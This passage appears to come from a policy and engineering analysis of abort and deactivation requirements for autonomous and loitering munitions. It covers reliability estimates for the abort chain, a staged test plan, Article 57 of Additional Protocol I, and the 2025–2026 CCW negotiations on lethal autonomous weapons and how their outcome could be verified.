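The comparison wouldn't detect that a retrained policy has become worse at breaking off. The policy could have the same states and permitted transitions but take two seconds longer to climb out of a dive. Testers would have to fly or simulate the dive to find the delay.

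The rule also has gaps that a contract needs to fill. The directive doesn't list the critical safety features, so the programme office should name the abort as one. The directive doesn't define how much worse an abort may get before it counts as "degraded", so a contract could require each new version to pass every abort test the previous one passed and to take no more than a tenth of a second longer to break off.

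Fast reprogramming can conflict with thorough retesting. A unit at war may want a new target-recognition model within days because the enemy has changed its camouflage. The unit can safely use one that soon only if the abort doesn't depend on the model and the abort tests run automatically. The directive assigns the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer to issue detailed guidance on testing AI in weapons, and the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering to oversee the metrics.

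### The whole chain

A termination system that meets the range figure is only part of an abort. For the school bus on the hilltop, the six steps of a commanded abort reduce to four probabilities. The values are illustrative:

| Step | Probability of success |
|---|---|
| The crew notices the bus, decides and sends the order in time | 0.9 |
| The munition receives the order | 0.8 |
| It accepts the order as genuine | 0.999 |
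| The termination equipment works | 0.999 |

If the steps are independent, the abort succeeds with probability 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.999 × 0.999 = 0.72.

In 1,000 such attacks, the crew would react too late in 100, and the order would not get through in another 180. The two steps that engineers can test most thoroughly would account for only one or two of the 281 failures. Making both perfect would leave the probability that the abort works at 0.72, but raising the probability that the order gets through from 0.8 to 0.9 would increase it to 0.81. If the strike would kill or injure ten people, the expected number of casualties is about 2.8. Counting only failures of the termination equipment would give 0.01.

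A lost-link rule may help more than a better radio. Suppose the munition breaks off by itself 95 per cent of the time when the order doesn't arrive. The 0.8 then becomes 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.99, and the whole chain reaches 0.89. This works only if the munition detects the loss before it is too late to turn away, and if the commander accepts that jamming will stop some attacks.

Assuming independence can make the estimate too low or too high. If the camera picture and the abort order use the same link, some late reactions and lost orders will happen in the same attacks, and the abort will succeed slightly more than 72 per cent of the time. But an enemy is most likely to jam during the dive. If jamming reduces reception to 20 per cent, the abort will succeed only 18 per cent of the time, whatever the average reception over the whole flight.

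The official who approves the weapon needs the figure for the whole chain, including the effects of the crew's eyesight and the enemy's jammers. A supplier can fairly object to being held contractually responsible for those, so its own figure can cover the equipment alone. Launch rules in the eCFR already go some way towards covering the whole chain. They require operators to include the subsystems used to decide on an abort when they describe a highly reliable system, and to calculate the public risk both with the abort working and with it failing.

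### A test plan in order

Testers run the cheapest tests first to find simple faults before they risk an aircraft. In every test, a trial should count as a success only if the weapon reaches its required end state in time.

1. On the bench, testers connect the real receiver, arming device and cut-off, with a dummy load in place of the detonator. They send 2,995 genuine orders, which takes 50 minutes at one per second, and mix in forged and replayed ones. The orders should be spread over many receivers and include weak signals and extreme temperatures. A few units then go through overstress tests.
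2. Next comes fault injection. Testers freeze the flight computer, drain the main battery, feed the receiver stale data and replace the policy's commands with bad ones. With ten faults there are ten single cases and 45 pairs. Repeating all 55 in each of five flight phases takes 275 trials, few enough to run them all.
3. In simulation, testers run the whole attack many thousands of times with real operators in some of the runs. The aim is to find the conditions in which the abort has the least time or the weakest signal. Before each flight, they should write down what the simulator predicts. If the flight differs, they correct the simulator before relying on it again.
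4. Testers then fly the munition with an inert warhead and jam the link, first during the search and later in the dive. These flights measure how often an order gets through and whether the lost-link rule works when it doesn't.
5. The hardest flights test an abort at the worst moment that simulation has found, such as the last second at which the supplier promises a wave-off, with a tailwind and the antenna turned away. An ordinary crew operates the munition and doesn't know whether a dummy bus will appear.
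6. After each update, an automated set of bench and simulation tests runs again, followed by a few flights. Earlier results count only for parts that haven't changed. If the abort receiver has its own software and wiring, its 2,995 trials remain valid after engineers retrain the policy, whereas the timing of a wave-off flown by the policy has to be measured afresh.

The number of flights in the fifth step determines the reliability the programme may claim. Twenty-nine flights without a failure show a reliability of at least 0.9 under the tested conditions. A weapon whose real reliability is 0.95 would complete all 29 without a failure only 23 per cent of the time, so the plan should state beforehand how many extra flights a failure requires. If engineers change the design after a failure, the count for the changed part restarts at zero.

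### Signs that a claimed abort is hollow

An evaluator can often detect a weak claim from the test report without flying anything:

- The supplier gives a success rate but not the number of trials. "100 per cent successful" after five trials shows a reliability of only 0.55.
- The report counts an abort as successful when the munition acknowledges the order. Starship's late break-up in 2023 followed a correct command.
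- Every test used a clear link and an operator who knew that an abort was coming. These conditions remove the two largest causes of failure in the chain.
- The tested version isn't the one on sale, because it carried a removable termination kit or ran older software.
- The reliability calculation multiplies the figures for duplicate parts without considering what they share.
- The calculation assigns the learned policy a failure rate but doesn't explain which situations it covers or who chose them.
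- Nobody can say how the weapon behaves if the abort fails, or the crew has no way to check the abort before launch.
- The report leaves out failed trials as "invalid", or covers only the last of several test series. A system with a reliability of 0.9 has a 5 per cent chance of passing 29 trials in a row. If the supplier runs ten such series and reports the best, the chance rises to 38 per cent. An evaluator should therefore ask for the log of every abort ever attempted, including those in development.

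## Check the requirement against international law and the rules under negotiation

A government can rewrite its own directives and range standards, but it can't free itself from a treaty so easily. The treaty rule closest to an abort requirement is Article 57(2)(b) of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions that mainly governs wars between states. Forces must cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that one of these conditions applies:

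- The target is not a military objective.
- The target has special protection, as a hospital does.
- The expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage.

The radar on the hilltop is still a military objective after the school bus arrives, so only the last condition can apply. The commander has to compare the expected deaths on the bus with the value of destroying that radar at that moment. If the bus is full of children, the harm would be excessive for almost any radar. If the bus is empty and its driver has walked away, the attack may remain lawful. If the radar turns out to belong to a civilian airport, the crew must stop the attack whatever the expected deaths.

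A crew can suspend an attack by waving off the munition and leaving it circling, or cancel the attack by diverting the munition into the sea. The article doesn't specify what must happen to the munition afterward, but the same treaty requires constant care to spare civilians, so a crew can't comply by diverting a live warhead into a nearby village.

The conditions also determine what the crew must be able to see. If their display shows only radar signals, they can't see a bus, a red cross on a roof or an airliner on the runway. A commanded abort would still work mechanically, but it would rarely help them obey the law.

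### Who has the duty

More than 170 states are parties to the protocol, including Russia, China, the United Kingdom and Ukraine. The United States, Israel, India, Pakistan, Iran and Türkiye are not. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the laws of war, concluded in a 2005 study that the duty is also customary law, which binds even states that have not joined the protocol. The customary rule requires each side to do everything feasible to cancel or suspend the attack. The United States accepts a duty to take feasible precautions but has criticised the study's methods.

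The article doesn't specify who must stop the attack. When the United Kingdom ratified the protocol in 1998, it declared that this duty applies only to those who have the authority and practical possibility to stop the attack. Under this reading, a soldier who sees the bus but has no link to the munition would have no duty to abort, although they could still warn the crew.

### Must a state build weapons that it can stop?

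Lawyers disagree about whether Article 57(2)(b) obliges states to build weapons that can be stopped, or only to stop weapons that can be stopped. The British declaration supports the narrower reading, because nobody has a practical possibility of stopping a munition that has no receiver. Military practice also supports it, because armies have fired shells, rockets and homing missiles since 1977, and states have not treated these weapons as unlawful merely because they cannot be recalled.

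The wider reading relies on the neighbouring rules, which require planners to take all feasible precautions when choosing weapons and methods. If a state leaves a receiver out of a weapon that could easily carry one, its own decision makes it impossible for crews to abort or recall the weapon, and that impossibility later excuses them.

The narrower reading fits the wording better, since a duty to cancel an attack does not require anyone to buy equipment. But the rule on choosing weapons still matters in practice. If a unit has two munitions that could destroy the same radar, and only one has a wave-off, the commander would struggle to justify using the other beside a school. If the unit has only the munition without a wave-off, the commander must judge the attack by the harm expected at launch.

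The comparison with artillery also weakens as flights get longer, because a loitering munition may search for half an hour, and its crew may not know at launch which object it will attack.

Autonomy raises another problem with the words "becomes apparent". Suppose the munition's camera records the bus but sends no pictures back. If the danger must be apparent to a person, the duty never arises, and an army could avoid it by removing the video link. The best answer is the duty of constant care, which applies before anyone has seen the bus. A programme office can avoid the dispute by requiring both a video link and the ability to abort, or by restricting munitions without them to places where civilians are very unlikely to appear, such as the open sea.

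States should settle this in the legal review. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires each party to determine whether international law would prohibit a new weapon in some or all circumstances. A reviewer can approve a weapon for use on the open sea but not in towns, as long as the crew's manual includes the restriction.

### The clause on deactivation

States have discussed more specific rules under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict weapons such as mines and incendiaries. Decisions under the CCW require consensus, so one country can block them. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, the talks take place in a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), which has worked since 2024 on a draft called the rolling text.

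In the 18 December 2025 version of the *Rolling text* from the GGE on lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS), states "should" ensure that these weapons "can be deactivated in a timely manner and/or" have a mechanism for self-destruction, self-deactivation or self-neutralization.

The word "should" makes this clause a recommendation, so a state that didn't follow it would break no obligation, even if the text became a treaty. The clause is also in a list of measures introduced by "inter alia" (among other things), so a state could argue that it had chosen different ones. A later paragraph requires states to take the listed measures into account in design, development and use. A state would therefore have to consider a deactivation function but could decide against one.

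The words "and/or" matter even more to an engineer, because they let very different weapons meet the clause:

| Munition | Meets the clause? | If a bus appears | If an enemy jams the link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radio abort, no built-in limit | Yes | The crew can stop it | Nobody can stop it |
| Self-destruct after 60 minutes, no receiver | Yes | Nobody can stop it | The timer still works |
| Fuze battery that runs flat after a day, no receiver | Probably | Nobody can stop it | The battery still runs flat |
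| Radio abort and self-destruct timer | Yes | The crew can stop it | The timer still works |

Only the last munition covers both cases. The Harpy, when used fully autonomously, resembles the second because it destroys itself if it finds no radar.

Changing "and/or" to "and" would close this gap, but it would also exclude small munitions that can carry a timer but not a command receiver, along with many fire-and-forget missiles. States that own such weapons have a reason to keep "and/or". Negotiators could instead require a command link based on flight time, for example on any weapon that searches for more than two minutes after release.

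"Timely" also needs a numerical limit. Deactivation within ten seconds is fast enough for a munition that is still circling but too slow for one in its final dive. States have already agreed on failure rates and deadlines in the 1996 mine protocol, an older part of the same convention.

#### The clauses around it

A neighbouring measure in the December text limits a weapon's autonomous operation by type of target, duration, area and number of engagements. Another confines the weapon to a defined perimeter and to military objects. Combined with a self-destruct timer, these measures limit the harm that a weapon can do when its crew can't stop it, but they don't end an attack that has gone wrong. If a munition without a receiver may make three attacks in 30 minutes and the first hits a civilian lorry, its crew can only wait for the other two. Lowering the permitted number of attacks to one would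 protect civilians better than shortening the timer.

The measure on machine learning recommends that the system not be able to modify its mission parameters "significantly" without human intervention, including through real-time learning. *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* (Acheson, 2026) reports that some observers objected to that word. They had reason to, because if a policy widens its search area by 5 per cent ten times, each change looks minor but the area ends up 63 per cent larger. A specification can avoid the problem by requiring every change to be measured against the limits the crew entered before launch, or by allowing no changes.

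A separate provision covers changes that engineers make between missions. States should review modifications that significantly affect target identification, selection and engagement, or the weapon's anticipated effects. If retraining only makes a policy slower to break off an attack, the change might not trigger this review unless the state counts late aborts among the "anticipated effects". It might not trigger the US check for new operating states either.

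The strongest language in the draft is an outright ban on using weapons whose effects in an attack nobody can anticipate and limit as humanitarian law requires. A munition with no abort function, timer or boundary would be hard to defend under that ban, so the ban may do more to encourage abort functions than the clause written for them.

### What happened to the clause in 2026

In March, the US delegation rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead, according to Varella (2026), *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*. The chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, issued a new version of the text on 5 June. It became the substantive part of the draft final report on 7 July, he said when the last session opened on 31 August (United Nations, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), machine transcript).

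Paragraph 36 still included the deactivation measure when Bonnie Docherty delivered Human Rights Watch's statement, *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), on 1 September. She listed the ability to "deactivate or neutralize" the weapon among the paragraph's components that states should keep.

In open session that week, Russia and the United States concentrated on other provisions. According to a United Nations transcript, Russia objected that predictability, traceability and explainability were unclear concepts. It also wanted to delete a paragraph that applied the whole set of elements to design and development. The United States opposed a separate prohibition on weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit, which it considered unclear and already covered by existing rules. Pakistan's delegate defended the concepts,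 arguing that a commander can judge a weapon's effects beforehand only if its behaviour is predictable, and that investigators can't establish responsibility afterwards if nobody can trace what it did.

Delegates negotiated paragraph 36 itself partly in closed evening meetings, so the public record may not show who wanted to change the deactivation measure.

The chair's revised draft of 3 September dropped a paragraph against manufacturing or acquiring autonomous weapons that can't comply with humanitarian law. Cuba, Chile, New Zealand and the Philippines expressed concern or regret, according to another United Nations transcript. The group adopted its report by consensus in the early hours of 5 September, although the report is dated 4 September.

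Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) lists what was cut from the final version, including design and development, ethical considerations, and the references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. The group names Russia and the United States among the states that insisted on changes. The following week, France said the text also lacked legal reviews of modified systems and limits on a system modifying its own mission parameters. Panama regretted the loss of some guidance on how to apply human control in practice. Both statements are in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, the transcript of a preparatory meeting.

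Hours before the adoption, Türkiye was still interpreting a sub-paragraph on mission parameters (United Nations transcript), which suggests that the limit was removed at the very end. None of these accounts mentions the deactivation measure, so they don't establish whether it was kept or in what form. Anyone citing it should take the wording from the final report, which the UN disarmament office, UNODA, lists as CCW/GGE.1/2026/3, not from the December or June draft.

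Removing the words "design and development" weakens any deactivation measure, wherever the measure appears in the text, because a munition has an abort function only if someone specified it years earlier. On the day of an attack, a commander can limit the munition to a smaller area but can't add a receiver for an abort signal.

#### Which weapons the elements cover

The final report characterizes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technological components that is "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" without intervention by a human operator. Because this characterization depends on what the system can do, it covers a Mini Harpy with a fully autonomous mode even when a crew is flying it manually.

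The chair also recorded the group's understanding of a "specific group of targets" as a group that the people planning or carrying out the attack have themselves determined, such as one particular formation. Specifying only a category of targets, within which the system picks objects for itself, doesn't exclude a weapon from the characterization. The US directive draws a similar line between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons. A homing missile that nobody can stop might therefore fall outside the elements if its crew fires it at one chosen formation, though Article 57 still governs the attack.

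In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), the lawyer Aurel Sari criticises the broad phrase "operating together". Earlier drafts covered only components that were "functionally integrated" with a weapon. Under the new wording, the system could be a changing network in which one sensor finds a target, another confirms it and a third unit fires. Sari is concerned about the legal review of all those parts, but the same problem affects deactivation. Switching off the whole network could disable sensors that protect troops elsewhere, so a requirement has to specify which part must stop.

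### What different parties want from deactivation

China has given the most prominent role to the ability to stop a weapon. Its 2018 position paper listed five characteristics of the weapons it wanted to ban: lethality, full autonomy throughout the mission, no way to terminate the device once it has started, indiscriminate effects, and a capacity to evolve by learning in ways that exceed human expectations. In 2022 China divided autonomous weapons into unacceptable ones, which have these characteristics, and acceptable ones, which people can suspend at any time.

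If a weapon must have all five characteristics to count as unacceptable, this ban would cover almost nothing. A manufacturer could avoid it by adding a cheap command receiver, however badly the weapon distinguished soldiers from civilians. China would also have to explain how its own fire-and-forget missiles meet the standard that a weapon can be suspended at any time. If one characteristic were enough, the ban would cover many ordinary weapons. The distinction between weapons people can stop and weapons they can't is useful as a minimum requirement for lawful use, but not as a definition of what to prohibit.

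In draft articles submitted to the CCW in 2023, the United States and several allies instead started from existing humanitarian law. They treated self-destruct, self-deactivation and self-neutralization mechanisms as precautions that can reduce harm to civilians. The December clause uses the same three terms. Which precautions an army must take depends on what is feasible, and this suits armies that sometimes need a weapon to keep operating despite jamming.

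The same year, the United States launched a Political Declaration on the responsible military use of AI, which more than 50 states have endorsed. It recommends safeguards against failures, such as the ability to disengage or deactivate deployed systems that show unintended behaviour. The wording closely follows the Pentagon's Governable principle and has the same weakness, since a state might satisfy it by suspending a type of weapon after an accident. The declaration isn't legally binding, and neither Russia nor China has endorsed it.

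Russia sees no convincing case for new restrictions. At the preparatory meeting in September 2026, its delegate accepted that human control helps ensure compliance with the law, but insisted that each state should choose its form. On this view, a state could decide that a launch order is enough control. Türkiye likewise said that references to control don't require constant direct human control in every phase. It added that the "must" provisions bind each state only as far as its existing obligations do, which is important because Türkiye is not a party to Additional Protocol I.

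In 2021, the ICRC called for human supervision that allows timely intervention and deactivation, along with limits on targets, duration, area and scale. In a working paper for the final session, it wanted states to keep every element of the draft and add a ban on autonomous weapons that target people (ICRC, 2026). Other autonomous weapons should attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, and not civilian buildings that soldiers are using. The ICRC would therefore ban an anti-personnel system even if a human could switch it off.

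Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, also wants that ban. It told the final session that users must adequately understand a system and limit its operation and effects. In its March statement, *Box IV* (2026), the coalition called for the recommended measures on reviews, testing and training to become legal requirements.

The choice between "control" and "judgment" affects what a lawyer can demand. Judgment can end when the commander approves the launch, whereas control suggests some continuing influence over the weapon. The United Kingdom favoured the phrase "control and human judgment", and Greece preferred the earlier word order but accepted the new one because the text made clear that humans exercise the control (United Nations transcript). Neither word order specifies when control may end.

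### The conference and the summit of November 2026

The CCW's Review Conference met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November and ended without a mandate for a binding treaty. Jurist reports that the expert group will instead "elaborate" an instrument in 2027 and 2028, and that states will decide only afterwards whether it should be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, had proposed negotiations on binding rules. Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported such rules or were open to them. The United States favoured voluntary norms, while Russia raised procedural objections and argued that existing law covers these weapons.

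The UN disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the outcome of the talks a "significant achievement" but conceded that it could also be viewed pessimistically, according to *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News. The ICRC regretted the outcome.

No binding CCW clause on deactivation can therefore apply before 2028, and probably not for some years after that. A protocol takes effect six months after 20 states have accepted it, and it binds only the states that accept it. But a munition designed in 2026 may well remain in service into the 2040s. Leaving room for a command receiver would let the programme meet a later rule on deactivation without replacing the stock.

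The same month, Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. However, no written statement released after the talks contains that agreement, according to *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (Voice of America, 2026). The Chinese account, which Catherine Thorbecke (2026) quotes in *The AI arms race has a new front*, refers more generally to keeping AI "always under human control". Trump mentioned joint guardrails without giving details.

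Bessent's version would not require an abort even if both governments confirmed it. A commander who approves a search area and a type of target is involved in the decision, although the munition may then fly for an hour with no link to anyone. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed a narrower point in writing, that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. That statement also concerns the launch, not what happens afterward.

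### Could anyone verify a duty to deactivate?

The CCW has no inspectors, and its mine protocol relies on annual reports and consultations between its members. Several states resist anything more intrusive for autonomous weapons. Russia objected even to a paragraph requiring each state to have effective internal mechanisms for investigating incidents, because it regarded this as interference in domestic affairs. Türkiye said the final report should not require states to share source code or training data.

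An inspector could examine a munition and confirm that it had a receiver, a cut-off and wires between them. This is easier than judging how well a neural network recognises a bus, which is another advantage of an abort path without learned components. But the hardware doesn't prove that the abort function works. The day after the inspection, the owner could install a software update that makes the receiver ignore every order.

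A demonstration would be better evidence. Inspectors could choose munitions at random from a stockpile, and the owner's crew could use test keys to send each one an abort command in a shielded room. The inspectors would see the motor stop without learning the wartime keys or frequencies. If one munition in 20 had no working abort, a random sample of 59 would include at least one of the defective munitions 95 per cent of the time. If the rate were one in 100, they would need a sample of 299 for the same chance of finding one. The main weakness of this test is that the owner may show only one of its stockpiles.

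Investigators can get some evidence from wreckage without any agreement. Ukrainian specialists found no antenna for communicating with an operator on the drone that exploded in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026. If several wrecks of the same type had no receiver, that would be strong evidence against a state's claim that its munitions could be called off. Finding a receiver would be much weaker evidence for such a claim, because investigators could not tell whether the crew had the key or was watching. Self-destruct mechanisms are easier to judge from wreckage, since clearance teams can count the munitions that failed to destroy themselves.

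States are more likely to agree to be open about their methods than to accept inspection. At the September meeting, the United States proposed voluntary exchanges on how states implement the law, and India suggested using the group to discuss national practice. A state could publish its abort requirement and the number of trials and failures without revealing how the receiver works. Rivals would have reason to doubt the figures, but they could at least compare them with evidence from the wrecks they recover.

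Outsiders could partly verify compliance with a duty to deactivate. They could check whether the deactivation equipment exists and, if the owner cooperates, whether it works. They could hardly check whether crews would use it in time. For most states, the main check would still be their own legal review, which the treaty doesn't oblige them to publish.

### An abort doesn't replace control before launch

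An attack that would be unlawful at launch doesn't become lawful because someone may call it off. Article 57 places the duties of those who plan an attack in one sub-paragraph and the duty to cancel or suspend it in the next, and a force has to meet both. The law therefore doesn't allow a commander to launch a weapon on weaker evidence, even though being able to stop it at any time might make that feel acceptable.

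A simple calculation supports the same conclusion. Suppose that hasty planning leads to 50 attacks in every 1,000 that somebody ought to stop, and careful planning leads to 10. An abort that succeeds 72 per cent of the time, as in the illustrative chain for the school bus, would reduce the 50 to 14 and the 10 to about three. The abort would have to succeed more than 80 per cent of the time for hasty planning with it to leave fewer such attacks than careful planning without it, and enemy jamming could push the success rate below that level at any moment.

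Control before launch can't replace the abort either. The crew on the hilltop may have checked the radar, the road and the school timetable, and the bus can still come early. The December draft reflects this by listing deactivation alongside limits on targets, time and area as ways to ensure human judgement and control. But its wording is loose enough to let a state pick one measure and neglect the rest. A national requirement can prevent that by stating in one sentence that the crew must be able to justify the attack at launch without counting on an abort, and must still be able to abort it if the planning fails.
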